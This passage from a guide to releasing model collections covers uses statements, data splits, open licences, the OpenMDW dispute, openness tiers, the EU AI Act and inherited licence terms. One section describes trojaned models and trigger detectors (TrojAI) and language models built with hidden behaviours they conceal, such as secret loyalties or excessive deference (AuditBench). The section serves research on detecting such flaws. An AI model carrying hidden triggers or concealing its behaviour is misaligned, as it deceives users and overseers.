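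Something similar seems to have happened in TrojAI, a US government research programme on finding hidden triggers in trained models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a linear detector that looks for triggers in the weights. It is scored by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random poisoned model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MNIST networks that each began from random weights, the detector scored 0.54. After the researchers sorted the weights within each layer by size, which removes the effect of their order, it scored 0.87. On three groups of traffic-sign classifiers, which probably started from public base models, it scored between 0.96 and 1.0 with unsorted weights, and sorting made the results worse. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shared starting weights,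 since the architectures and images differ too, and the detector also scored 1.0 with unsorted weights on one group of networks with random starts. Still, it is a good reason for anyone releasing models to state which ones share starting weights.

### Small networks and neighbouring checkpoints

Tiny networks are easy to study, but results from them may not hold for large ones. The smallest networks in the 2022 collection have 2,464 or 2,864 weights, and the ResNet-18 networks have roughly 4,000 times as many. Schürholt and colleagues left out the raw-weight predictions for the ResNet-18 networks because the input would have been too large. Layer statistics still predicted the accuracy of these networks, with an R² of 96 to 97 per cent. But only the seed varies in the three ResNet-18 zoos, so nobody can tell from them whether the predictions would stay accurate if the learning rate also varied.

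For most findings, then, the right label is "not tested". For hidden triggers there is some evidence of failure. Reese and colleagues conclude that methods based on weights work best on small models and get much worse on large, complex ones, where the traces of a trigger become statistically insignificant. A releaser of small networks might write:

> We obtained these results on networks with fewer than 3,000 weights. They are only hypotheses about larger networks until someone repeats the experiments there.

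Users may also be tempted to split a collection at random by checkpoint instead of by run. Most runs in the 2022 collection have 51 checkpoints, one from before training and one after each of 50 epochs. If a random 70 per cent of all checkpoints go into the training set, then for 91 per cent of test checkpoints from the middle of a run (1 − 0.3 × 0.3), the method has trained on the same network one epoch earlier or later.

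Users can easily make this mistake even when the releaser supplies a better split, so the documentation should include a warning:

> A random split by checkpoint will overstate how well a method works on new networks, so all checkpoints of a training run should be in the same set.

The second sentence limits the warning to one kind of claim. Someone reconstructing missing epochs within a run has good reason to train on neighbouring epochs. In the fixed-seed zoos, keeping each run's checkpoints together is not enough, because separate runs share starting points.

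### Models with deliberate flaws

Some researchers build models with hidden triggers or harmful behaviour so that others can test ways of finding and removing such flaws. A model that misbehaves reliably is useful for this purpose and nearly no other. The uses statement has to make the purpose clear to researchers and deter people who want a working model.

For TrojAI, NIST built and released collections of clean and poisoned models in a series of rounds. The record for Round 4, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2023), covers 1,008 image classifiers for artificial traffic signs, half of them poisoned. NIST gives the purpose as "to develop software solutions for detecting which trained AI models have been poisoned". This is a good statement of intended use because it names a task and makes clear what success would look like. The US government's data catalogue adds that the dataset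 is "intended for public access and use", but that only describes who may have the files.

In the October 2024 language-model round of NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, the purpose changes from detecting triggers to mitigating their effects. A longer card, NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024*, adds the base models, the measure of success and a description of every file. Neither page includes out-of-scope uses or a safety warning. The training set for this round contains only two models, one clean and one poisoned, which is enough to check that a program runs but far too few to show that it works. A note about this limit would have been useful. The card also describes each folder as holding a question-answering model, which looks like text left over from an earlier round. Uses statements are easy to copy from one collection to the next, so releasers should reread them each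 time.

NIST is much blunter about poor quality. Its *challenge round 0 dry run test dataset*, from the trial round, carries the warning "It should not be used for research" and sends readers to the later rounds. After finding a software bug in Round 1, NIST listed by number four models that were labelled as poisoned but contained no trigger, and wrote "These models should not be used." In 2025 it released a collection of rejects and spare models, *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025). It warned that they might be "poorly trained and unfit for their stated purpose" and told users to check each model's metadata before deciding whether it is useful to them.

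These warnings protect researchers from bad results, but they don't protect people who might run a poisoned model without knowing it. That omission is probably minor for classifiers of imaginary traffic signs. The case for a safety warning is stronger for language models, because people can run them as chatbots.

A future card for the TrojAI models could also include a warning that a good detection score in one round is weak evidence about models from another. Reese and colleagues found that detectors easily overfit to the features of a single round. Their linear detector scored an AUC of 0.99 in a round of image classifiers but only 0.52 in a round of object-detection models, where another team's method reached 0.93.

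In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 language models with hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, including excessive deference to users and secret political loyalties. The models rarely admit to these behaviours when asked. The stated purpose is to develop alignment auditing, the search for hidden or unintended behaviour in AI systems, as a "quantitative, iterative science". In automated tests described in the announcement, all 56 models showed their intended behaviour at well above the original model's rate, which is good evidence that they are fit for this purpose.

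Sheshadri and colleagues report two findings that would fit well in a uses statement. First, how easily an auditing agent (a language model that investigates another model with a set of tools) exposed a behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers had made the model, so an auditing score applies to models made the same way. Second, tools that produced accurate evidence by themselves often failed to help the agent reach the right answer, so choosing tools for an agent by how well they perform without it is a use that is known to fail.

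The announcement has no warning against deploying the models. The auditing-agents organisation hosts the team's models on Hugging Face, and its page there lists 154 models without any description or general warning.

Other releasers write much plainer warnings. In *em-bad_medical-narrow*, a card for a model that gives unsafe medical advice, cds-jb calls the model "a research artifact, not an assistant". The card tells readers not to deploy the model, serve it to users or act on its advice, and then explains what the model is for. This order is sensible because someone who reads only two lines will still learn the most important thing. The card for *sdf_can_detangle_em*, a set of small add-ons to language models, has a similar warning and also discloses "measured confounds", meaning that some of the groups under comparison differ in more ways than the one under study. Researchers therefore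 can't safely draw some comparisons between the models.

When a releaser leaves a model's intended use blank, somebody else may fill it in with a guess. Featherless AI, a commercial host, offers one model for chat on its page *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-prism4-synth-doc-secret-loyalty*. The host notes that the model's card lacks details and that the name suggests some undisclosed special purpose, yet it describes the model as "intended for general language generation tasks". On its page for a sister model, *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-prism4-synth-doc-reward-wireheading*, the host reports that most sections of the card contain only "More Information Needed". A warning at the top of each model's card would have given the host better information to copy.

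Detection benchmarks pose an extra difficulty, because a label on each poisoned model would give away the answer. The simplest solution is to attach the same warning to all the models, clean ones included:

> Any model in this collection may contain a hidden trigger, even if it performs well on ordinary inputs. The collection is for developing and testing methods that find or remove triggers. Deploying these models or building other models on them is out of scope.

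### Are such lists worth writing?

One objection to listing intended uses is that nobody can foresee every use of a collection. Schürholt and colleagues invite uses "beyond the defined benchmark tasks". The models rejected from TrojAI are an even better example. For one language-model round, NIST accepted poisoned models only if their triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. Reese and colleagues later tested the four best detectors on 12 models whose triggers were too weak to qualify. All four detectors had a perfect AUC on the official test set, but their results on the rejected models varied widely and were at worst close to chance. The rejected models had exposed a serious weakness in the detectors, and a strict list of permitted uses might have discouraged the experiment.

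The sceptic could add that releasers write these lists to protect themselves, so that if something goes wrong they can point to the paragraph the user ignored. NeurIPS partly concedes this when it recommends an explicit warning because it "protects both your work and downstream users". Meta's entry on unlawful uses seems to protect only Meta, as users already know that they must obey the law.

A list of out-of-scope uses can be useful even if the releaser can't foresee every misuse. It should contain the mistakes that the releaser is best placed to see. Schürholt and colleagues, for example, knew from the start that the same ten seeds recurred throughout a zoo, whereas a user might notice only after publishing. For uses that nobody foresaw, the reasons for the exclusions matter more than the list. NIST handles this well in its warning about the rejects, by explaining why the models missed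 the official rounds and leaving users to judge whether that matters for their own work.

The charge of self-protection is fair against some entries and not others. A reasonable test is whether an entry would change what a careful user does. NIST's notice about the four mislabelled models passes this test easily, and it was more embarrassing for NIST than silence would have been. General warnings about misuse mostly fail it. But even a well-written list does little to protect people who never download a model and may be harmed by what someone else does with it. The person using the model may not have read the card, and the card may not mention the risk. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) found a risk assessment in only six of the ten cards it examined.

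A uses statement also does not bind the people who do read it. Schürholt and colleagues released the 2022 collection under CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone use the material for any purpose if they give credit. If the collection's documentation later listed a use as out of scope, the licence would still permit it. NeurIPS offers the example wording "strictly not recommended for clinical deployment or commercial applications", but under an open licence a company could still sell a product based on the data.

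The wording should therefore not imply more authority than the document has. "We advise against" and "this fails when" are accurate, and a plain "do not" is fine as a warning. "You may not" suggests a legal restriction, and if the licence contains none, readers will not know which document to believe. Meta can describe uses as prohibited because its card refers to a licence and an acceptable-use policy that prohibit them. A releaser who wants to forbid a use, not just advise against it, needs similar terms or control over who gets the files.

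## Choosing an open licence

A statement of intended uses advises people on how to use the models, but it does not give them legal permission, which requires a licence. If a collection has no licence, copyright law reserves most copying and sharing to the rights holder, so a careful researcher can do little with the files even if the authors meant them to be reused. This omission is common. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) cites Stalnaker and colleagues, who found that only 37.8 per cent of models and 27.6 per cent of datasets on Hugging Face declare a licence in machine-readable form.

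An open licence lets anyone use, change and share the material for any purpose, with at most light conditions such as keeping notices, so it can't include an acceptable-use policy. The choice is simplest for someone who trained every network from scratch, because a releaser who built on someone else's base model may not be free to choose an open licence.

### The rights in each part of a collection

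A typical release contains training code, weights, documentation, logs of the training runs and sometimes data. Four kinds of rights may cover these materials. Copyright protects original expression by a human author, such as a program or a readme. A patent protects an invention, such as a new training method, even against people who invented it independently. The database right, which exists in the European Union and the United Kingdom but not in the United States, protects a substantial investment in gathering, checking or presenting a database's contents. Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential.

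Copyright covers most code and documentation, though perhaps not code that an AI system wrote with little human input. The code may also implement a method that somebody has patented. Logs consist mainly of facts, such as a network's accuracy after epoch 12, and copyright does not protect facts. Bundled data often belongs to someone else, and then the releaser can't license it and would do better to link to the original. Trade secrets matter least, because publishing information ends its secrecy. Researchers should also check whether they or their university own the rights, since only the owner can grant a licence.

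The weights are the hardest part to classify because it is unsettled whether copyright covers them. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* quotes Michael Dolan, who runs legal programmes at the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open source projects, describing a file of weights as "basically data" with no copyrightable works in it. Caldeira (2025), in *Simplifying AI Model Licensing with OpenMDW*, takes a similar view. Both were promoting a licence designed around that view, so they are not neutral, but the argument is serious because the researcher chooses the training set-up, not the weights. If two networks differ only in their seed, no human choice explains the difference between them.

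The usual argument for copyright in trained weights rests on a weak analogy with compiled programs, which are protected even though they are also strings of numbers that nobody typed. A compiler translates the programmer's own text into another form, but training does not translate the training code, and the same code produces different weights when it runs on different photographs. A court might still find enough human authorship in a network that somebody shaped with unusual care.

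A collection may have some protection as a whole even if the individual networks have none, because copyright can cover an original selection or arrangement. But someone who trains a network for every combination on a grid of settings has selected very little. The database right is also doubtful, because the Court of Justice of the European Union held in a 2004 case about British horse-racing data that money spent on creating data does not count as investment in a database. On that reasoning, a group that trains 50,000 networks may have a weaker claim to the right than one that gathers 2,000 existing models from Hugging Face and checks them.

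The copyright owner of a picture stored in an Implicit-Zoo network might also have a claim over the network's weights, regardless of who trained them.

An open licence is still useful when nobody knows which rights exist, because it gives users permission in case the releaser holds rights in the weights. Its conditions are less certain to bind users. If no right covers the weights, a user who ignores a requirement to credit the authors may have broken no law, unless a court treats the licence as a contract. Asking for a citation as an academic courtesy is therefore safer than relying on the licence to secure one.

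### Five licences, clause by clause

MIT and Apache 2.0 are software licences. CC BY 4.0 comes from Creative Commons, which writes licences for creative and scholarly works. The Linux Foundation publishes CDLA-Permissive-2.0 (Community Data License Agreement) and OpenMDW-1.1, which is specifically for models. All five licences allow commercial use and disclaim warranties.

| Licence | What users receive | What they must keep when sharing | Outputs | What ends the permission |
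|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Broad permission to use, change, share and sell the software and its documentation; no list of the rights involved | Copyright notice and licence text | No clause | No termination clause |
| Apache 2.0 | Copyright and patent licences; no trademark rights | Licence text, existing notices, any NOTICE file, and a notice in each changed file | No clause | Suing over patents in the work ends the patent licence only |
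| CC BY 4.0 | Copyright and similar rights, including database rights; no patent or trademark rights | Credit, copyright and licence notices, a link to the source where practicable, and a note of any changes | No clause | Any breach, but permission returns if the user fixes it within 30 days of discovering it |
| CDLA-Permissive-2.0 | Permission to use, change and share the data; no list of the rights involved | Licence text | No restrictions on results, which include trained models | No termination clause |
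| OpenMDW-1.1 | Permission under copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights | Licence text, and applicable notices of copyright and origin | No restrictions | Suing over patents or copyright in the materials, except in response to a similar suit, ends everything |

The column on outputs matters for a model collection because researchers also use zoos to generate new networks. Hardly anyone would try to control an image classifier's labels, but under MIT, Apache 2.0 or CC BY 4.0, somebody could argue that a generated network is an adaptation of the networks it came from, and that the original conditions therefore apply. The argument may well fail, but CDLA-Permissive-2.0 avoids it by listing machine learning models among the results that users may share freely. OpenMDW-1.1 probably has the same effect, although it does not define "outputs".

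The conditions on sharing can also be awkward. A programmer who changes a source file under Apache 2.0 can note the change in a comment at the top, but many weight files have no obvious place for one. Someone who converts 10,000 checkpoints to lower precision will probably have to put the notice in a separate file, which may not satisfy the licence. Researchers who combine many collections under CC BY 4.0 have to credit the creators of each one, but they can do so in any reasonable manner, such as a link to a page with all the names.

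Patents are a good reason to prefer Apache 2.0 to MIT for code, though they hardly matter for a table of accuracies. If a university patents a training method and releases the code under MIT, users have to argue that the licence's broad wording covers the patent, whereas Apache 2.0 includes an express patent licence.

These differences explain why the Model Openness Framework, a scheme for classifying model releases, recommends different licences for different parts. Caldeira summarises its advice as a software licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT for code, a data licence such as CDLA-Permissive-2.0 or CC BY 4.0 for weights and datasets, and a Creative Commons licence for documentation. Actual practice is less consistent. *open source ai discovery*, an exploratory analysis of models on Hugging Face, found that Apache 2.0 was the most popular software licence, followed by MIT. Creative Commons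 licences were also common, although Creative Commons advises against using them for software.

The text of the chosen licence should stay exactly as published. Stenberg (2026), in *OSI approved the curl license*, describes small edits to the MIT licence text for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. For years people still called the result the MIT licence. Then SPDX, a project that gives each licence a short standard identifier, decided that the changes were large enough to make it a different licence. Stenberg no longer remembers the reason for the edits and advises everyone else against making any.

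### The dispute over OpenMDW

OpenMDW (Open Model, Data and Weights) is intended to spare publishers from choosing a licence for every part of a release. The Linux Foundation (2026) released version 1.1 on 28 May, and NVIDIA announced that it would use the licence for future releases in four families of models. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), a post on the licence's own blog, reports 48 groups of releases from 12 publishers by the end of August. NVIDIA accounted for 30 of the 48, so adoption still depends heavily on one company.

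In August 2026, Dolan submitted version 1.1 of the licence to the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which keeps the best-known list of approved open source licences. In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) argues that software licences may not cover all the rights in a model release and generally don't address outputs. Academic researchers who wanted to follow the Model Openness Framework also told the Linux Foundation that working out which licence text belonged with which part was complicated. They wanted one licence for the whole release.

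Richard Fontana, a lawyer at Red Hat and a former OSI board member, told TechTarget that there was no "compelling reason" to choose OpenMDW over a standard licence such as Apache 2.0. He considers Apache 2.0 a good licence for weights because people use and understand it for both software and models. His argument is strong for code, but its strength for weights depends on how much the releaser cares about database rights and outputs, which Apache 2.0 does not mention.

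The strongest disagreement is about lawsuits. A user who sues over patents in the work loses only the patent licence under Apache 2.0, but under OpenMDW-1.1 a user who sues over patents or copyright loses every permission. Fontana (2026), in *For Approval*, gives the example of a person who believes a model infringes their copyright. If they sue the licensor, they may also lose the right to use Python code that came with the model. Fontana considers this especially troubling now, when many open source developers believe AI companies have misappropriated their work as training data.

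Chestek (2026), another lawyer in the discussion, wrote in *For Approval* on 29 August that two questions seemed to remain: whether a copyright suit should end the licence, and which materials the user would then lose.

Both sides accept that a licence may withdraw copyright permissions. Fontana acknowledged that under the Mozilla Public License 2.0, a patent suit ends the copyright licence too. Critics object to letting a copyright suit trigger the withdrawal. A company can infringe a patent without knowing that it exists, whereas infringing copyright requires copying. Chestek therefore objects that the clause makes an innocent developer give something up because of what may be another party's deliberate wrongdoing.

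Dolan replies that the developer can still sue and obtain every remedy, including an order to stop distribution. The developer would lose only permission to use a model they say is unlawful, and many other models are available. Dolan compares the clause to a lesson from the Linux litigation, in which the company SCO claimed that Linux infringed its rights while continuing to distribute it. Dolan also cites OCLC-2.0, an older licence that OSI approved even though any claim of intellectual property infringement ends it.

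This reply is fairly convincing for a single model but less so for a collection. A photographer might object to one network out of thousands and still have good reason to study the rest. Fontana points out that the licensed materials can include several models, possibly on different websites, and that the text does not make clear where one release ends and another begins. The owner of a zoo could reduce this uncertainty by listing exactly which files form the release. The risk is small for digit classifiers, since hardly anyone will sue over them, but more realistic for language models trained on other people's code.

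A releaser also can't put a whole collection under one licence if it includes somebody else's code under a different licence. For example, the releaser can't replace the MIT licence on somebody else's package with OpenMDW. Dolan accepts this and says that the package's owner continues to offer it under MIT. The releaser must therefore keep the original notices.

Another disputed sentence makes users "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights. Chestek fears a court could read it as a duty, so that a user who didn't investigate the training images would breach the licence. Dolan says it only places the risk on the user, and has offered to explain this in the published guidance. The sentence does not prove to releasers that the rights are clear.

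OSI had not approved OpenMDW by the end of August 2026. Chestek suggested considering version 1.0 instead, under which only patent suits end the licence, and postponing the copyright question until the law on training is more settled. The outcome is hard to predict from OSI's written definition of open source alone because, as Fontana notes, OSI's process allows it to reject a licence that fails to provide "software freedom", even if nobody can identify a specific rule it breaks. Releasers should check OSI's current list before calling OpenMDW an approved licence. Those who want a single licence but dislike the copyright clause can already use version 1.0.

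### What a releaser may call "open"

A release needs more than an open licence to count as "open source AI" under OSI's Open Source AI Definition, finalised in late 2024. The developer must also publish the weights, the code and enough information about the training data for people to understand how it built the system. It does not have to publish data it can't share. Critics think this concedes too much, because nobody can fully reproduce a model without its data. Dolan thinks a stricter rule would exclude many developers who can't legally share what they trained on.

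The Model Openness Framework measures openness by the licences and completeness by how many of the components the developer releases. A single file of weights released under OpenMDW is open but very incomplete. Most model zoos are more complete than commercial models, because the people who build them usually want others to have the training code and logs.

On 29 May, the G7 (2026), a group of seven large industrial democracies, set out four non-binding tiers in a document on AI openness. In *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, the industry analysis firm RedMonk applied them to 68 models it follows. It excluded 28 as closed and sorted the other 40 into the tiers.

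| G7 tier | Licence for weights and deployment code | Training code | Training data | Models in RedMonk's sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Open source | Required | All of it | 0 |
| Open Source AI | Open source | Required | All of it, or detailed information where sharing is legally or technically impossible | 0 |
| Open Weights AI | Open source | Not required | Not required | 20 |
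| Weights Available AI | Restricts some uses | Not required | Not required | 20 |

The upper tiers are reachable despite the zeros. RedMonk sampled models that compete commercially, and it names two families outside the sample, OLMo and Pythia, whose developers release the data, code and weights. Pythia is particularly relevant because its developers published checkpoints from throughout training so that researchers could study how language models learn.

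The G7's rule on data is stricter than that of the Open Source Initiative (OSI). According to the OSI, which helped draft the document, the G7 allows developers to withhold training data only when sharing it is legally or technically impossible. A zoo trained on ImageNet could not reach the top tier, because ImageNet's terms limit its photographs to non-commercial research and education. It might reach the Open Source AI tier if the releaser publishes the full training code, including every setting, and describes the images in detail.

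CC BY 4.0 and CDLA-Permissive-2.0 don't fit neatly into RedMonk's tiers, which sort models by whether OSI has approved their licence. OSI has approved neither licence, so a model zoo released under one of them would not qualify as Open Weights AI. It would not belong in Weights Available AI either, because the licences don't restrict uses. The G7 defines an open source licence by what it permits and refers readers to lists kept by OSI and the GNU project.

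The simplest solution is to avoid the label and state what is released. The G7 asks anyone who describes AI as "open" to state at least which components are available and whether restrictions apply. A statement such as "Weights, logs and training code are available under open licences; the training images are not included" is more useful to a researcher than the name of a tier.

### Whether the EU AI Act applies

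An open licence can also reduce a developer's legal duties. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to document them, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers that don't comply. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues summarise the four duties in Article 53 as technical documentation, information for developers who build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

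Providers of free, open-source models have only the last two duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. To qualify for the exemption, a provider must release the model under a licence that allows people to access, use, change and distribute it, and must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. A licence that bans commercial use would not qualify, so a researcher who adds such a ban as a precaution could have more paperwork to do.

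Most small research collections don't need the exemption because their networks are not general-purpose models. Under the Act, a general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines give a rough test with two criteria, more than 10²³ operations of training and the ability to generate text, speech, images or video. An image classifier with fewer than 3,000 weights meets neither criterion, and a collection of fifty thousand separate classifiers is not a general-purpose model.

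A collection of fine-tuned language models needs more thought because the base model may well be general-purpose. Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A researcher who trains small add-ons to a large language model will use far less than that. The Act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, but researchers may find it harder to rely on this exemption if they release a model under a licence that permits any use. A public demonstration that generates text or pictures may be subject to separate labelling duties.

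Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than four million descriptions on Hugging Face, along with discussions and records of changes, and found only about 1,500 items that really concerned the Act. Many of the descriptions assign responsibility for compliance without explaining how anyone will comply. Some state that the Act's rules do not apply because the model is not general-purpose. This can be a perfectly good statement, provided it includes the reason:

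> Each network in this collection has fewer than 3,000 weights and can only sort small images into ten classes. We therefore do not consider any of them a general-purpose AI model under the EU AI Act.

### A worked licence statement

The following statement is for an imaginary collection of small image classifiers. Its creators trained the networks from scratch, wrote the code themselves and did not include the training images in the release.

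> We release the code, configuration files and documentation (folders "code", "configs" and "docs") under the Apache License 2.0 (SPDX identifier Apache-2.0, full text in LICENSE-CODE). We release the weights, training logs and index files (folders "weights" and "logs") under the Community Data License Agreement, Permissive, Version 2.0 (SPDX identifier CDLA-Permissive-2.0, full text in LICENSE-DATA). You may use all of this material for any purpose, including commercial ones. Anyone who shares it must keep the licence texts and, for the contents of "code", "configs" and "docs", the notices that Apache 2.0 requires. We place no conditions on results that you obtain from the weights and logs, including new networks. It is unsettled whether copyright or database rights cover the weights, but if we hold any such rights, the CDLA licence applies to them. This release does not include the training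 images, whose sources and terms we list in "docs/sources". We ask users to cite the collection by its DOI, though neither licence requires it. If this summary differs from a licence text, the licence text applies.

The statement departs slightly from the Model Openness Framework, which recommends a Creative Commons licence for documentation, by using Apache 2.0 instead. Apache 2.0 expressly covers documentation and configuration files as well as code, and two licences are easier to follow than three. CDLA-Permissive-2.0 suits the weights because people will use them as data and it leaves users free to share what they train on them. It has no express patent licence, but patents are unlikely to matter for the weights of tiny classifiers.

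For language models that companies might want to run, Apache 2.0 is probably the better choice for the weights too. Companies' lawyers already know it, it includes a patent licence, and OSI has approved it, so the releaser could call the models "open weights" without dispute. OpenMDW makes more sense when code, data and weights are hard to separate and the releaser accepts its clause on lawsuits.

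The table of models should have a column for the licence identifier, so that someone who copies a few checkpoints out of their folders can still find the terms without the folder names. Dolan recommends the identifier LicenseRef-OpenMDW-1.1 for OpenMDW-1.1, which was not yet on the SPDX list in August 2026.

The licence field on the host's page needs checking as well. cross found that the page for one model, OpenSeek-Small-v1, had at times listed a different licence from the model's licence file. Someone who filters models by licence sees only the page, and may reject a collection they were free to use or accept conditions that don't apply.

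## Restrictions inherited from others and restrictions added

The worked licence statement was for imaginary creators who had made everything in their release themselves. Most collections contain or build on other people's work, and the releaser can't replace the terms of that work, as Dolan accepted for an MIT-licensed package. A wrong licence label can mislead users about those terms but doesn't change them.

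How far someone else's terms apply to a release depends on how the releaser used the work. If the release contains a copy, such as a folder of photographs, the owner's terms apply to that copy. If the releaser accepted an agreement to get the data, they must follow it, even where it is stricter than copyright law. If they only trained on the data, it is unsettled whether its licence restricts the weights. The NeurIPS warning about inherited restrictions applies to derivative works, and a trained network may not be one.

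One lawsuit suggests that copies of training data are a greater legal risk than training on them. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts the history of Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library that circulated under an MIT license label. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US federal court held that training on the books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Photographs in a model zoo are a much smaller matter, but the same distinction applies between training on a file and distributing it.

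### Tracing the terms

A releaser can trace inherited terms in seven steps, preferably before training anything:

1. List every file in the release and what went into it, including training data, base models, code packages and any models that generated training examples.
2. For each source, note whether the release contains a copy, contains a modified copy or only includes models trained on it.
3. Find the terms on the original maker's page, and save a dated copy of that page.
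4. Do the same for the source's own sources, until the trail ends. If there is no licence, write "no licence found".
5. Write down what each set of terms requires, such as credit, non-commercial use, sharing under the same licence, passing on a use policy or getting each user's agreement.
6. Compare these requirements with the planned licence. Where they conflict, leave the files out and link to them, ask for permission, put those files under their own terms or choose another licence.
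7. Publish the results in a table with one row per source, and add a column to the table of models that shows which sources each model used.

Step 4 is the easiest to skip, because a dataset's page often looks like the last source to check. Some conflicts in step 6 can only be solved by keeping the materials apart. For example, the GNU General Public License (GPL) lets people share modified code only if they add no further restrictions, so a releaser can't combine GPL code with material whose licence forbids certain uses.

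The column in step 7 matters most for fine-tuned models, since two models in the same folder may have parents with different licences. DeepSeek handles this well for its distilled models, which it made by training other developers' models on the outputs of its own. It offers them under MIT and also applies the licence terms of the original base models. NeurIPS makes reporting the licence of each source dataset optional, but a releaser who has traced these licences should include them.

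### The training images in the 2022 collection

The 2022 collection shows what can go wrong without this tracing. According to an appendix of *Model Zoos*, each zoo includes the image dataset used to train it so that others can extend the zoo. The CC BY 4.0 label covers the whole release, with no exception for the images. In their author statement, Schürholt and colleagues accept responsibility under CC BY 4.0 but don't mention anyone else's rights. The Zenodo description of the STL10 part, in *Model Zoo*, mentions neither bundled images nor third-party terms. A company could reasonably conclude that it may put the images in a product if it credits the authors.

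Three of the eight image datasets are enough to show the problem.

CIFAR-10 has no clear licence. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, asks users to cite a technical report but does not state any terms. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *CIFAR-10* lists CC BY 4.0 in its licence field, but the repository is a poor authority for the licence because another of its pages, *CIFAR-10* (2021), refers users to the original website for its policy on acknowledgements.

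CIFAR-10 is itself a labelled subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures from the web. The makers of that collection withdrew it in 2020, after researchers found offensive images in it and slurs among its labels, and asked people to delete their copies. CIFAR-10 has its own labels and is still widely used. But the copyright in the photographs presumably belongs to the people who took them, and a university can't license those rights on their behalf.

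SVHN, a set of house numbers from Google Street View, has much clearer terms. Stanford University's *The Street View House Numbers (SVHN) Dataset* marks both download formats "for non-commercial use only", and TensorFlow's *svhn* lists the licence as "Custom (non-commercial)". CC BY 4.0 allows commercial use, so the label on the 2022 collection contradicts the terms of the images it contains.

Tiny ImageNet consists of 64-by-64-pixel versions of ImageNet photographs, and people who share copies disagree about the licence. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet* leaves the licence field empty but requires users to accept the ImageNet terms before downloading. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Tiny ImageNet*, which describes another copy, lists an MIT licence. Mukherjee's *tiniest-imagenet-200* (2024) uses a database licence, which may be reasonable because that version contains only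 links and labels.

The safest assumption is that the ImageNet terms apply. They prohibit commercial use and allow researchers to share the images with associates and colleagues only if they first agree to the same terms. A public download can't meet that condition. The ImageNet team also states that it does not own the copyright in the images, so even its permission would not rule out claims by the copyright holders.

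Schürholt and colleagues could have excluded the images from the CC BY licence and listed the terms for each dataset. This would have corrected the misleading label on SVHN. It would not have been enough for Tiny ImageNet, because the releasers probably had no right to publish those files at all. It would have been better to leave the images out and write something like this:

> We license our weights, configuration files, performance records and documentation under CC BY 4.0. The release excludes the training images, which we do not own. A script downloads them from their makers and checks that the files are the ones we used. The makers of CIFAR-10 state no licence and ask users to cite their technical report. SVHN is for non-commercial use only. We found no licence from the makers of Tiny ImageNet, but its images come from ImageNet, which allows only non-commercial research and education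 and requires users to accept its terms. It is unsettled whether any of these restrictions also apply to networks trained on the images.

The full statement would need similar entries for the other five datasets. A download script is easy to write for CIFAR-10, since Krizhevsky publishes a checksum for every download. But links can break, and a zoo is harder to extend without its images. The bundled copies probably do little practical harm, because the images are easy to find elsewhere. Still, anyone who relied on the CC BY label to use SVHN commercially would have been misinformed.

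### How often licence terms disappear

The same thing happens throughout the field. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the licence labels of datasets and models on Hugging Face with those of applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Their data covered 364,917 datasets, 1,627,519 models and 136,375 code repositories that use the more popular models. In 35.5 per cent of the links between a model and an application, a permissive licence replaced restrictive terms. Restrictions had often disappeared earlier, when developers trained models on the datasets. At that step, developers kept only 20.7 per cent of non-commercial licences and 3.9 per cent of share-alike licences, which require people to release adaptations under the same terms.

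In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt and colleagues followed 232,270 complete chains, each from a dataset to a model trained on it to an application that uses the model. They use the term "licence laundering" for cases where a missing licence becomes a definite one along the chain, or one kind of licence replaces another. In 62.3 per cent of the chains, at least one item had no declared licence. Permissive terms remained in place from dataset to application 95.1 per cent of the time, but no category of licence with substantial obligations did so more than 7 per cent of the time.

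One example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small language model that 1,656 of the applications use. Its licence label is Apache 2.0, but of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no licence and three have share-alike terms. A developer who reads only the model's label will not learn this.

Among chains in which every item had a licence, the licence category stayed the same 65.4 per cent of the time from dataset to model and 86.4 per cent from model to application. Whoever releases a model collection is responsible for the dataset-to-model step, where most of the loss occurs. A few famous datasets cause much of the problem. The top tenth of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5 per cent of the cases in which a model gained a licence that its training data lacked. ImageNet-1K, the most widely used part of ImageNet, led to 243 models, 208 of which had a definite licence.

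Jewitt and colleagues count ImageNet-1K as having no declared licence, although anyone who downloads it from ImageNet must accept strict terms. Restrictions can therefore apply even when the licence field is blank, which is why the releaser checks the original maker's page in step 3.

These numbers show how rarely the original terms remain visible to the last person in the chain, but not how often anyone broke the law. Jewitt and colleagues compared labels, and a programmer may put their own code under MIT without claiming to relicense a model that the code downloads. Training on a dataset also may not trigger its licence. The sample is unusual too, since it consists of popular models with declared training data. Only 7.1 per cent of models on Hugging Face have such a declaration.

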